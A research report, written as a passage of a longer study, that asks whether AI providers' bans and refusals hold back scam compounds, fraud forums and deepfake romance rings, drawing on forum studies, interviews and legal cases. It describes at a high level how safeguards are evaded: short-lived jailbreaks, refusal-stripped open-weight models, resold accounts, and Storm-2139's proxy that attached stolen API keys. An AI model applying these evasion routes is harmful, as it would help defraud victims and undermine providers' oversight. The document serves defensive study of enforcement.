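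Model quality may matter to groups that depend on conversation, which would explain why the Telegram bot for romance scammers recommended Claude. Lin and colleagues' 2025 study describes a similar pattern at Muah.AI, an erotic role-play service with more than 14,000 active users. The service ran two small uncensored models under its own labels and reserved stronger ones, including GPT-4 and GPT-4o, for its more expensive subscriptions. This suggests that customers would pay for better conversation, although, unlike romance-scam victims, they knew they were talking to software.

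Mistrust and habit are harder to measure. The compound managers fear surveillance through Chinese models. This is reasonable for a chatbot run by a Chinese company, but a downloaded model doesn't have to send anything to its developer. If managers don't distinguish between the two, they will avoid many of the strongest open-weight models because they are Chinese.

Groups may also stay with closed models because bans cost them so little. In the earlier example, a compound whose accounts lasted 30 days paid 67 cents a day per worker to replace them. At that price, it has little reason to install a local model, and we couldn't infer from its continued use of ChatGPT how much it would lose if a ban really kept it out. Some groups may have switched to open-weight models without knowing it, since some resellers appear to pass off small ones as closed models.

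Each of these explanations implies a different result for the substitution test. If setup is the obstacle, a group under a lasting ban would lose some money and perhaps a few weeks. If closed models are more persuasive, its losses would continue for as long as the ban did. If enforcement is weak, the group has not yet lost anything.

There is some evidence that criminals are already moving to models they run on their own computers, where defenders can't observe them. Flashpoint's *Global Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) describes such a shift in the first half of the year. Flashpoint sells companies a service that monitors criminal forums and chat channels. Its report gives no figure for local use and doesn't separate fraud groups from hackers. Flashpoint also infers the shift partly from people needing less help on forums, which could have other causes. By contrast, Hughes and colleagues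 found in their much longer collection of forum posts that criminals had mostly adopted mainstream products. Complaints on the same forums about the quality of offline models are more direct evidence of what users lose by switching.

### The surveillance platform in Mali

A group can use a closed model to build a system and an open-weight model to run it. The clearest published example is Lakana 360, a Malian surveillance platform that a consultant built with Claude for the state intelligence service. Anthropic says the platform was designed to monitor about 25 million SIM cards on the country's three mobile networks.

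A language model running on the agency's own premises wrote the dossiers on people's phone numbers. Claude did not analyse the intercepted calls and messages. The platform also let officials order a dossier without first showing a warrant, as the operator had requested.

When Anthropic banned the consultant, he lost the model he had used as a software engineer, but the agency kept the platform. Further development would require human programmers or another model. The gap between open-weight and closed models matters more for this work, because a model several months behind may struggle with a large and complicated program.

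A dating-app business could divide its work in the same way. If the studio had run its personas on its own servers, Anthropic's ban would have delayed new features, but the personas in its existing apps would have kept messaging users. A provider can prevent more of the work if it finds such a customer early, but by then the customer may have done nothing more suspicious than ask for help with a chat app.

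Mali's intelligence service is a poor guide to what most fraud groups can afford, and a dossier doesn't have to win its reader's trust as a scam message does. But the arrangement is not unusual. A China-based developer of electronic-warfare software, whom Anthropic banned, had also connected his system to a model on his own network while using Claude to build it.

### What model hosts and developers can still do

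A site such as Hugging Face can label or remove uncensored models. Lin and colleagues found that only 1,916 of the 11,598 they identified (16.5%) carried the site's warning that a model is not for all audiences. Hugging Face relied on users to report problems. The researchers recommend that it search for uncensored models itself, and their method shows that it could do this with fairly few resources.

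Many of these models would remain available after being taken down. About a third of them, 3,826, were also on at least one of five other sites, and nobody can delete the copies on users' computers. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) puts the number of text-generation models on Hugging Face at more than 200,000, so a determined user could also remove the refusals from another one. Taking models down would mainly hinder people who don't know where else to look. It would also affect security researchers and novelists, who have legitimate uses for a model that doesn't refuse.

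Companies that run open-weight models for customers have more control, because they can monitor use and close accounts as OpenAI does. A fraud group that chose the $410 option in the cost example would again be subject to a provider's controls. But the host would have the same difficulty recognising a romance scam, and the group could switch to one of many other hosts or rent its own chips for another $1,270. Lin and colleagues also want cloud and training services to vet the data that customers use to modify models. Vetting could catch openly harmful answers, but a file of affectionate messages for training a romance-scam model would look innocent.

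Licences offer little protection. A quarter of the uncensored models behind the 52 web applications had terms that restricted commercial use, and the applications charged for them or used them commercially anyway. A fraud group is even less likely to comply with such terms.

Developers have the most influence before release. They can train a model to refuse harmful requests, try to make that training harder to undo, or decide not to publish the parameters. Some put much less effort into safety than others. GLM-5.2 is only a few months behind the leading closed models in capability but far behind in safety, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

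Developers can also leave dangerous material out of the training data. This makes some sense for a narrow subject such as engineering viruses, which most users never ask about. But fraud requires fluent language, a sympathetic tone and the ability to keep track of personal details, and a developer can't remove those without making the model much less useful for everyone else.

If current open-weight models are already good enough for fraud, withholding future ones would not help much either. When OpenAI retired its older models in 2024, three criminal chatbots stopped working. But a group that has downloaded an open-weight model can keep using it as long as it has a computer that can run it.

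## Do offenders themselves report being held back?

Users of criminal forums complain that jailbreaks stop working within days and that the models they can run themselves are worse. Former scam compound workers mention no such trouble in the published interviews, and describe ChatGPT as a routine part of the job. The complaints come mostly from small-time offenders, so they are weak evidence that safeguards hold back organised groups.

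### Complaints on criminal forums

Hughes and colleagues conducted the largest study of what offenders say about AI. They used CrimeBB, a Cambridge Cybercrime Centre archive of more than 15 years of posts from forums and chat channels about hacking, fraud and other illicit ways to make money. They searched it for AI terms and kept the 97,895 threads started between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and 10 December 2025.

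They read 3,203 of these threads closely, including two random samples of 300 each. They used a language model to select the other 2,603, about 81% of the total, for discussion of "vibe coding", which means having a model write software from plain-language instructions, and of similar uses in hacking. The researchers warn that the selected threads would have been misleading by themselves, and that the random samples gave a truer picture of what forum users do. One of the researchers also read more than 20,000 further discussions.

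Forum users mostly adopted mainstream products. Developers kept advertising criminal chatbots such as WormGPT until late 2024, and many people asked for free access, but there was very little discussion of anyone using them. Many reviewers did not find them particularly useful. The apparent developers of one conceded that it was only ChatGPT without the restrictions.

Users increasingly turned to jailbreaking the mainstream models instead. They had some success at first, but after late 2024 they complained that working jailbreaks were hard to find and usually lasted a few days or a week. Many said that DeepSeek had lighter restrictions than the American models. Others shared jailbreaks for open-weight models, where a jailbreak keeps working because the downloaded model doesn't change. But users found these models slow, demanding on hardware and much less capable.

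The forums also have a busy trade in accounts for the main chatbots, and users ask for help evading bans much as they once did for social media. Not all of this demand comes from safeguards, because many users were hitting usage limits and wanted a cheap premium account.

Hughes and colleagues conclude that guardrails, their term for refusals and similar restrictions, usefully hinder novices. Even when people can get round a restriction, doing so takes time and money, which makes it harder to build a large operation. The researchers don't expect this to deter a motivated attacker.

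The friction would affect novices more because a vendor can spread the work of finding a jailbreak across many customers. Suppose a jailbreak takes four hours to find and lasts a week. A novice working alone would spend four hours every week, while a vendor whose software serves 200 scammers would spend the same four hours, or just over a minute per customer.

### Are safeguards what stops the novices?

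The same study gives reason to doubt that guardrails explain the novices' lack of success. Novices could already try criminal chatbots that supposedly refused nothing, and the researchers found no significant evidence that these helped them either. According to more experienced users, novices didn't know what to ask for and couldn't spot the model's mistakes. Novices also had ready-made scripts, which were often more useful than AI. Removing the guardrails would probably not have made many of them competent hackers. Some of the criminal chatbots ran on weak models, though, so a novice might do better with an unrestricted version of the best model.

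Fraud requires less technical knowledge, and forum users used AI mainly for low-level fraud and get-rich-quick schemes. People who ran romance scams, or sold sexual chat while posing as someone else, used models to talk to more people at once and to produce more convincing pictures and voices. One user claimed to answer messages in a cloned voice and, in rare cases, to make live deepfake video calls.

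These users complained mainly about their market. They thought potential victims had become wary of automated messages, and some were now getting romance from chatbots instead. One said a complicated question could easily expose a model that was handling conversations by itself. Some users argued that a real person's attention had become more valuable and that they should charge more for it.

Refusals don't feature among the complaints that Hughes and colleagues report from romance scammers, probably because models rarely refuse friendly messages.

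### Claude and fake resellers in 2026

The researchers later extended their collection to 10 July 2026, for a total of 175,290 threads, and read 575 of them. From January, forum users widely adopted Claude for programming, as the software industry was doing. They mostly used it to write the ordinary code behind an illegal business, not for anything specific to crime. Beginners still complained that they couldn't get useful results, and people who did finish a project often couldn't make money from it.

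A language model selected 548 of the 575 threads, so this sample leans further towards programming than the earlier one. In a separate keyword count, mentions of Claude rose rapidly in early 2026. That supports the finding about adoption but doesn't show what people used Claude for.

Jailbreaks became more elaborate, which Hughes and colleagues take as a sign that AI companies were having some success in blocking them. Users asked how to remove the watermarks that mainstream models add to images. They also talked more about phone farms (many phones controlled by one operator) and about routing traffic through home internet connections, both of which help people get round tech companies' device checks. Few people would go to this trouble if the checks weren't in their way, so these requests are better evidence of a constraint than general complaints are. But the phone farms seem to be used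 mainly to run bots, so they don't show how hard it is to get access to an AI model.

Fake offers to resell access to Claude also became noticeably more common. Buyers already faced the risk that a real reseller would supply a different model from the one it advertised. An established group can reduce these risks by staying with a supplier it trusts, but a newcomer has to guess which sellers are honest.

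### Eight mentions of AI among the bank fraudsters and launderers

Sundriyal and colleagues counted mentions of AI on the darknet forum Dread to try to find out which parts of the fraud business AI has reached. They collected 67,976 posts and 305,048 comments from nine communities, dating from February 2018 to January 2026, and searched them for 32 AI-related expressions. Only 1,102 of the posts and comments, or 0.3%, contained one.

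| Stage of fraud | What the communities discuss | Posts and comments | Mentions of AI | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical capability | Hacking | 65,332 | 682 | 1.04% |
| Stolen data | Payment cards, card skimmers | 102,059 | 96 | 0.09% |
| Technique | General fraud, refund fraud | 171,290 | 286 | 0.17% |
| Forged identity | Fake IDs, forgeries | 16,645 | 30 | 0.18% |
| Execution | Banks | 6,467 | 3 | 0.05% |
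| Extraction of money | Laundering | 11,231 | 5 | 0.04% |

ChatGPT had 375 matches, while WormGPT, FraudGPT and three similar products had 109 combined. This fits the Cambridge finding that offenders prefer mainstream products, although people also mention tools they have only read about.

The hacking community accounts for 682 of the AI mentions (62%) and the last two stages for eight, partly because the communities in those stages are smaller. If they had mentioned AI as often as the general fraud and refund communities did, there would have been about 30 mentions. Eight is still low, but the gap is much smaller than the comparison with hacking suggests.

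Sundriyal and colleagues also suggest that new tools reach the later stages after a delay. ChatGPT became available in 2022, but the banking community first mentioned AI in May 2024 and the laundering community in February 2025. These dates are a poor basis for estimating the delay, because there were only three mentions in the banking community and five in the laundering community, and a single earlier post in either would have changed its date.

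The "execution" category also covers less than its name suggests, because it draws on a single community, which discusses banks' security, what triggers their fraud checks, and malware that gives a criminal remote control of a computer. A scammer who uses ChatGPT to translate a love letter is also carrying out a fraud, but has little reason to write about it there. The listed search terms also omit "AI" on its own, so the count would miss a post that said only "AI answers my messages".

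### Why silence is hard to interpret

People may stop discussing a tool because it failed, or because they have learned to use it. Hughes and colleagues link the decline in discussion of criminal chatbots since early 2024 to disappointment. Discussion of AI for mass-producing web articles also declined, but they suggest this was because users had shared methods that worked and no longer needed advice. The researchers could not have distinguished failure from routine use by counting posts alone, but they also read the posts, which makes both explanations plausible.

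Hughes and colleagues also argue that if AI had transformed cybercrime, the forums would by now have a market in specialised tools and guides. This is a reasonable test for people who trade on forums, but scam compounds buy their software elsewhere. Di Girolamo found that the makers of KT Smart Translation and of 007TG, a software suite used by scammers in the Philippines, sold mainly through Telegram, where 007TG alone had at least 13 channels. Organised fraud therefore has the kind of market that Hughes and colleagues looked for, but outside the forums they studied.

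The researchers acknowledge that open forums give little insight into closed groups, and they exclude serious organised crime from the study. They found almost no first-hand discussion of deepfakes in commercial fraud and think that only more professional operations do this work. Recruitment advertisements support this view. Malwarebytes' *Scam compounds hiring “AI models” to seal the deal* (2026) summarises a WIRED report on jobs in Cambodia, Myanmar and Laos that involve around 100 live video calls a day. A compound with a full-time performer doesn't need advice from a hacking forum. The small number of listings for uncensored models on three other forums should be interpreted with the same caution.

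### What compound workers say

Interviews with former workers bear more directly on organised fraud groups. Duncan Okindo, a Kenyan, spent four months in KK Park, a compound on Myanmar's border with Thailand. He told Reuters that he worked in a room with hundreds of other forced labourers, many of whom used the free version of ChatGPT (*ChatGPT Was Used ‘to Help Scammers Do Their Thing’*, 2025).

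Okindo contacted American estate agents while posing as a wealthy investor, such as a cattle rancher from Texas. ChatGPT helped him sound local. When an agent asked about cryptocurrency or the housing market in a particular town, he pasted the question into ChatGPT and sent back a credible answer. His bosses wanted at least two agents a day to deposit money, and they beat workers who missed their targets.

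Reuters could not verify all of this, but an anti-trafficking group confirmed that Okindo was among several Kenyans freed from compounds, and his account resembled those of about a dozen other forced labourers. One of two Burmese men who had worked elsewhere said ChatGPT let him court dozens of people at once.

Reuters does not report any of the three complaining about refusals or closed accounts. A ban on a free account would have done the compound little harm, since it had no subscription to lose and a supervisor could give the worker another login.

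Gressel and colleagues interviewed insiders, including AI specialists, managers and ordinary workers. One specialist said in November 2024 that language models saved time and made the scripts more convincing. The insiders named cost, not bans, as the main barrier to further automation, and the study reports no case of a ban interrupting work. Workers had to use a VPN, which added a step to their routine but didn't stop them.

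The insiders did describe obstacles created by messaging and dating companies. A trafficked worker in Cambodia said that scammers moved targets from WeChat to QQ, another messaging service, because WeChat's rules were strict. They also persuaded targets to delete their dating apps, because the scammers' own accounts there would soon change. Workers evidently noticed platform restrictions that affected their daily routine, and were willing to talk about them.

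The software that compounds buy suggests similar priorities. Of the 13 products in the 007TG suite, one gives each social media account its own internet address to reduce the risk of a ban, and another carries over data from banned accounts. In describing the products, Di Girolamo mentions no protection against losing access to an AI model. Customers may not have needed any, because the vendor supplied the model with the software.

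Safeguards may have had effects that this testimony doesn't show. A worker who shared an account or used a vendor's translation tool might never have learned that someone had replaced a banned account behind it. Okindo left KK Park in April 2025, two months after OpenAI published its first fraud case, so he may have missed stricter enforcement later. Neither Reuters nor Gressel and colleagues report asking specifically about bans.

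The workers may also have had few bans to report. AP (2026), which investigated the compounds' software with C4ADS and the documentary programme FRONTLINE, questioned how vigorously American technology companies enforce their rules against fraud. ChatGPT featured most prominently in the two software suites that AP identified. If enforcement was weak, the workers' silence about bans would be little evidence of what a determined provider could achieve.

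The people who manage a compound's accounts would be better placed to answer. An interviewer could ask them how many AI accounts they had lost in the past month and what the workers did until new ones arrived. A compound's internal records might also show this. Mohammad Muzahir, who was trapped in a compound in Laos, gave WIRED a large amount of material from it, according to Cybersecurity Ventures' *Scam Compound Trafficking Victim to Cybercrime Whistleblower*.

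### Prices as a measure of safeguards

Hughes and colleagues also propose using the price of getting round a safeguard as a measure, which doesn't rely on offenders' descriptions of their own difficulties. They found a 2023 advertisement for AI-generated nude images of real women, at $1 for one or $75 for 90. Few people would pay a specialist if anyone could make such images with a mainstream model, so the researchers suggest that tracking prices for these services over time could indicate how well some guardrails work.

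Early 2026 offers a test of the idea, because Grok's image generator, built into the social network X, was then producing sexualised images of real people with very few restrictions. If prices reflect the strength of guardrails, specialists should have had to charge less during that period. Hughes and colleagues don't report whether they did.

The premium that buyers pay for forbidden output over similar permitted output is a better measure than the raw price, which also falls when computing gets cheaper. Suppose the price of a forbidden image falls from $1 to 70 cents while that of an ordinary one falls from 40 cents to 10. The forbidden image is 30% cheaper, but the premium is still 60 cents, so evading the guardrail costs as much as before.

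The sharp rise in underground account prices in 2026 could reflect either more bans or more buyers. Sales figures would help to separate the two. If sales fell as prices rose, accounts probably became scarcer, whereas if sales rose too, demand probably grew.

Advertised prices also leave out the money that buyers lose to fake sellers. If one offer in three is fake and buyers can't tell which, a buyer needs an average of 1.5 purchases to get a working $20 account, at an average cost of $30. If half the offers are fake, the average cost is $40. The spread of fake Claude offers could make bans more expensive to evade even if the advertised price never changed. To measure this, researchers would have to make test purchases or collect buyers' complaints.

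Fraudsters probably pay almost no premium to evade refusals in most scam conversations. The price of replacement accounts is more relevant to fraud, but only when considered with how long each account lasts. If the price doubles from $20 to $40 while the average life rises from 7 days to 28, the cost per day falls by half, from $2.86 to $1.43. Someone who looked only at the price would wrongly conclude that bans had become more effective.

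Prices on hacking forums may also differ from what scam compounds pay their own suppliers. Researchers would learn more by recording each week what Telegram vendors charge for AI translation and ready-made ChatGPT accounts, then checking whether those prices jump after OpenAI or Anthropic announces a round of bans.

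## What do lawsuits, arrests and marketplace closures show?

Lawsuits and police raids can do more damage to a fraud group than a ban by an AI company, because they can remove its staff, money and suppliers, while a ban removes only a tool. But the fraud trade often recovers from lawsuits and raids too, and few people have measured what happens after them. No public case appears to show that an AI company's usage records led to the arrest of a fraud group.

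### Microsoft's case against Storm-2139

In late July 2024 Microsoft noticed that someone was using its customers' API keys to make images that its rules prohibit. Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025) says thieves took the keys from several customers, including companies in Pennsylvania and New Jersey. That December Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in a federal court in Virginia. In February 2025 it named four developers, who appeared to live in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam.

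The network, which Microsoft calls Storm-2139, had three groups. Creators wrote the tools, providers adapted and supplied them, often at several price levels, and users made the images. A user typed a description into a simple program, which sent it to a server run by the network. The server added a stolen key and forwarded the request to Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service, where it looked like a request from a paying customer. The system could also replace the metadata that marked the image as AI-generated.

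Microsoft alleges that the network made thousands of harmful images, including sexual images of celebrities. The complaint doesn't mention scams, but a scam compound could buy text from a network like this, and the complaint shows why a provider would struggle to stop it.

The users needed no accounts with Microsoft. When Microsoft confirms a pattern of misuse, it normally emails the customer, who in this case was the victim of the theft. The customer might then cancel the key, but the network could switch to another one. Some of the developers also had versions of the server software that worked with Google's or several other companies' AI services.

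Three of the seven users in the amended complaint apparently made nothing that Microsoft prohibits, and may only have wanted free or cheap access. A scam compound using stolen keys to translate friendly messages would look much like these three, so Microsoft would have to notice that the keys were stolen.

The court let Microsoft seize a website that the network depended on. According to Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI*, members then blamed one another, and some suspected members emailed Microsoft's lawyers to inform on others. One email described a server with more than 3,500 users, though the sender may have had reasons to exaggerate. Microsoft considers the members' reaction evidence of a powerful deterrent. They do seem to have feared exposure, which few people would fear after losing a $20 account. But Microsoft has not published how many requests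 were made with stolen keys before and after the seizure, so it's unclear whether the trade shrank.

No judgment or arrest in the case has been publicly reported. In February 2025 Microsoft was preparing to refer members of the network to police in the United States and elsewhere, and it withheld the names of two Americans to avoid interfering with possible criminal investigations. Microsoft's *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008*, a timeline that runs to June 2026, says the company cut off the network's revenue but mentions no convictions.

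### Hong Kong's deepfake romance rings

Hong Kong police have arrested members of several groups that used face-swapping, but press reports of the two largest cases don't name the software. In August 2023, according to the Hong Kong government, police broke up the first of these groups, a smaller syndicate suspected of stealing identities and using AI to change faces.

In October 2024 police arrested 27 people from a romance-investment ring that had taken HK$360 million (US$46 million). Lo reports in *Hong Kong fraudsters use deepfake tech to swindle love-struck men* that the ring had opened a year earlier in a 4,000-square-foot industrial unit. The scammers, mostly men, used deepfakes to appear as attractive women on video calls. Their targets included men in Hong Kong, mainland China, Taiwan, India and Singapore. The ring also recruited digital media graduates, who helped build its fake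 trading platform.

The raid removed much of what the ring needed to operate. Police seized more than 100 phones and a large amount of computer equipment, according to The Standard's *Police arrest 27 for deepfake love scams totaling 360m*. They also found luxury watches and a little over HK$200,000 in cash, less than 0.1% of what the ring had taken. Unless police froze much more in bank accounts, most of the money was already gone.

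Less than three months later, police arrested 31 people from a second ring, which had taken HK$34 million from victims in Taiwan, Singapore and Malaysia. The Star's *Hong Kong police arrest 31 who used deepfakes to scam victims* (2025) describes two offices in neighbouring buildings, where recruits, including students, worked in two shifts. Police charged five people with conspiracy to defraud and released the others on bail.

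Reports differ on how much police seized. The Star puts it at HK$100 million in cash, handbags and watches, while The Standard's *31 arrested for fraud and money laundering involving 34mn including HKPL footballer* puts it at HK$10 million. The larger figure would be almost three times what the ring had reportedly taken, so the smaller one seems more likely.

Police were investigating whether the two rings were connected. If so, the first raid had not shut down the business, and if not, a separate group had been running the same kind of fraud in the same city.

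If these rings ran face-swapping software on their own computers, seizing the computers and arresting the operators may have been the only way to stop them from using it.

The drop in recorded deepfake cases is too small to show that the arrests worked. The police counted three cases between the start of 2023 and May 2024, and a paper submitted to the Hong Kong Legislative Council (2026) reported none between January and May 2026. Three cases in 17 months is about 0.9 every five months. If cases occurred at random at that rate, about 41% of five-month periods would have none.

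The count is also weak evidence of how often groups use deepfakes. Victims abroad may never contact Hong Kong police, and victims who don't realise a face was fake won't report a deepfake. Large cases continued after the two raids. The Standard's *HK police upgrade Scameter app with AI engine scam rankings* reports that the city's largest fraud in the first nine months of 2025, at HK$145 million, involved a deepfake of someone the victim knew.

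Wider crime figures don't show whether safeguards constrain organised fraud either. Fraud cases in Hong Kong fell by 2.9% in 2025, but online investment scams, the type both rings ran, rose by nearly 60%, according to TVB News' *Fraud cases in Hong Kong fell by 2.9 percent last year* (2026). Factors other than safeguards may have caused both changes.

Older methods still work. Yau (2026), in *Hong Kong police arrest 61 in crackdown on phone scams*, reports a 46% rise in phone scams. Most of the 54 cases in the crackdown were "guess who I am" calls, which don't require a cloned voice, though one might help. The caller lets the victim name a friend or relative, then pretends to be that person.

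### Suppliers of accounts and computers

Microsoft did report a before-and-after figure for one seizure, its 2023 action against Storm-1152. This Vietnam-based business created about 750 million fraudulent Microsoft accounts and sold them to other criminals. Microsoft says the action reduced fraudulent sign-ups by about 60%, but it doesn't say how long the reduction lasted or whether Storm-1152's customers committed less fraud.

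The result is relevant to AI companies because they also face bulk registration. But even a severe shortage of accounts might not make AI unprofitable for a compound. In the earlier example, a compound with 200 workers paid $133 a day to replace banned accounts at $20 each. If a seizure tripled the price, it would pay $400 a day, still far less than the $2,000 a day that AI added to its takings.

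RedVDS supplied computers instead of accounts. From $24 a month, customers could rent a virtual computer, control it over the internet and discard it after use. Many used them for phishing or to divert business payments. In one month, more than 2,600 of these machines sent Microsoft's customers an average of a million phishing messages a day.

Microsoft (2026) announced in January that it had taken the RedVDS marketplace offline, working with German authorities and Europol, the EU's police agency. It initially linked RedVDS to about $40 million in American losses since March 2025, but put the figure at $70 million in a later timeline. One pharmaceutical company lost $7.3 million.

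The investigation also provides rare evidence of the tools fraudsters use. Microsoft's *Inside RedVDS* (2026) reports that some customers used ChatGPT or other OpenAI tools to write phishing emails in English. Investigators also found that some had used Microsoft's own Copilot and the writing assistants Grammarly and QuillBot. In hundreds of cases, attackers used face-swapping, video-manipulation or voice-cloning tools, which Microsoft does not name.

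If OpenAI had banned these RedVDS customers, they would still have had several other ways to improve their English. Closing RedVDS cut many groups off on the same day from the computers they rented from it. But they could rent computers elsewhere. RedVDS would also not be hard to rebuild, because it owned no data centres, rented servers from at least five hosting companies, and could set up a new machine within minutes. Microsoft seized two web domains and announced no arrests. It has not published figures on phishing after the closure.

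Microsoft evidently expects some of its targets to come back. According to its timeline, the company is still acting against Lumma Stealer, a program that steals passwords, to keep it from re-forming. Microsoft also keeps finding and disrupting new servers that run pirated copies of Cobalt Strike, a security-testing tool that criminals use for break-ins.

### Huione, Prince Group and the compounds

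Huione Guarantee was a Telegram marketplace where scam compounds could find money launderers, stolen data and face-changing services. It held a buyer's payment until the seller delivered, which let criminals trade with strangers. In May 2025 the US Treasury proposed cutting off its parent company, Huione Group, from the American financial system. Telegram closed the marketplace's channels about two weeks later.

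Huione's vendors soon moved to Tudou Guarantee, a similar Telegram market. Elliptic, a company that traces cryptocurrency, found that within weeks Tudou was handling nearly as much money as Huione's market had. Huione had bought 30% of Tudou the previous December, so it kept a share of the business.

The trade in face-swapping software also survived the closure. Haotian AI launched its free Telegram bot two months later and was still advertising new tools in April 2026. Telegram closed a place where vendors met customers, but the vendors kept their software and could advertise in new channels.

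In October 2025, US prosecutors targeted a much larger organisation, the Cambodian conglomerate Prince Group. They charged its chairman, Chen Zhi, with conspiracy to commit wire fraud and money laundering, and alleged that Prince ran scam compounds with forced labour, which the company denies. They also sought the forfeiture of about 127,000 bitcoin, then worth around $15 billion, or 13–17% of the UN's regional estimate of scam losses in 2025. But the bitcoin had been built up over years, so losing it need not have reduced what any compound took from victims soon afterwards.

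Cambodia arrested Chen in January 2026 and sent him to China. Tudou wound down its public Telegram groups the same month, and thousands of people left Cambodian compounds as the government promised a crackdown. These events probably disrupted far more fraud than any AI ban has, but the number who left doesn't show how many went to work in another compound. OpenAI was still exposing a network around Poipet in July.

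Hong Kong police have also targeted the people who move the money. *Hong Kong police arrest 69 over laundering HK$200m from cross-border fraud* (Yu, 2026) describes an operation against a syndicate that used mule accounts to launder the proceeds of investment scams. The HK$200 million comes to about HK$2.9 million per person arrested. Whether the scammers lost anything depends on how much money was still in the accounts and how soon they could recruit new mules.

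### Damage and recovery time

| Action | What it removed | Published effect | Evidence of recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storm-1152, 2023 | A seller of fake Microsoft accounts | Fraudulent sign-ups fell by about 60% | Unknown |
| Hong Kong ring, October 2024 | 27 people, phones and computers | None | Police found a similar ring within three months |
| Storm-2139, from December 2024 | A website and some members' anonymity | Members informed on one another | Unknown |
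| Huione Guarantee, May 2025 | A marketplace | The marketplace closed | Tudou handled nearly as much money within weeks |
| Prince Group, from October 2025 | The chairman and about $15 billion | Thousands left Cambodian compounds | OpenAI reported a network around Poipet in July 2026 |
| RedVDS, January 2026 | Computers used by many groups | The marketplace went offline | Unknown |

The harm to a group depends on what it loses and how long the replacement takes. In an earlier example, AI added $20,000 to a group's weekly takings, and closing half its mule accounts cut those takings from $100,000 to $50,000. A ban that kept the group from using AI for two days would cost it about $5,700. If the group needed a week to replace the mule accounts, their closure would cost it $50,000, nearly nine times as much. A permanent loss of AI would cost the group more than that after two and a half weeks,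 but groups rarely seem to lose AI permanently.

An advantage of arrests is that experienced managers are harder to replace than accounts. Low-level staff are easier to replace than managers, particularly for groups that recruit students with promises of quick cash or hold trafficked workers. A raid that frees trafficked workers is worth doing even if the fraud continues elsewhere, but the substitution test doesn't count this benefit.

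Legal action is also slow. Microsoft sued Storm-2139 about five months after discovering the stolen keys, and the Hong Kong ring had operated for a year before the raid. A provider, by contrast, can close an account as soon as it recognises the user.

### Do providers' records lead to arrests?

An AI company could do much more damage to a fraud group by giving police the records from the accounts it bans. Prosecutors could use records such as Date Bait's daily victim reports or the Poipet network's lists of workers' debts to identify managers, trace victims and show how a group controlled its workers.

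No public report appears to link the information OpenAI shared about the Poipet network to an arrest or seizure, and Anthropic reported no arrests in the dating-app studio case. Police seem to make little use of AI providers' conversation records, since Anthropic received only two requests for conversations in the second half of 2025. That count would not include information Anthropic volunteered.

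Microsoft has a better record of helping police, but it has done so as a software company whose brand and customers criminals target. In September 2025 it obtained a court order to seize 338 domains used by RaccoonO365, which sold kits for imitating Microsoft's sign-in pages and had added an AI-powered service. Microsoft's investigations with its partners led to arrests in Nigeria that December. In November 2024 Microsoft had seized 240 domains from Fake ONNX, another seller of phishing kits, and in February 2026 an Egyptian court sentenced members of that group to two to three years in prison. Microsoft also helped Indian police with the raids on the ring that had defrauded older people in Japan.

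Microsoft's accounts of these cases show that a company's evidence can lead to arrests when the company works with police for long enough. AI companies could presumably do the same, though the accounts don't mention records of what anyone asked an AI model.

Providers' records may have helped even though no public cases show it. Police often keep the source of a tip secret, and an investigation that began with a 2026 threat report may not have reached court yet. Providers could clear this up without identifying anyone by publishing how many fraud cases they refer to police each year and how many of those lead to arrests, frozen money or warnings to victims.

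The phones and computers police seized in the Hong Kong raids may show which models and face-swapping programs the two rings used, how they paid for them, and whether they had ever lost an account. If police published a short list of the software on those devices, it would be better evidence of what these two groups relied on than anything an AI company can see on its own systems.
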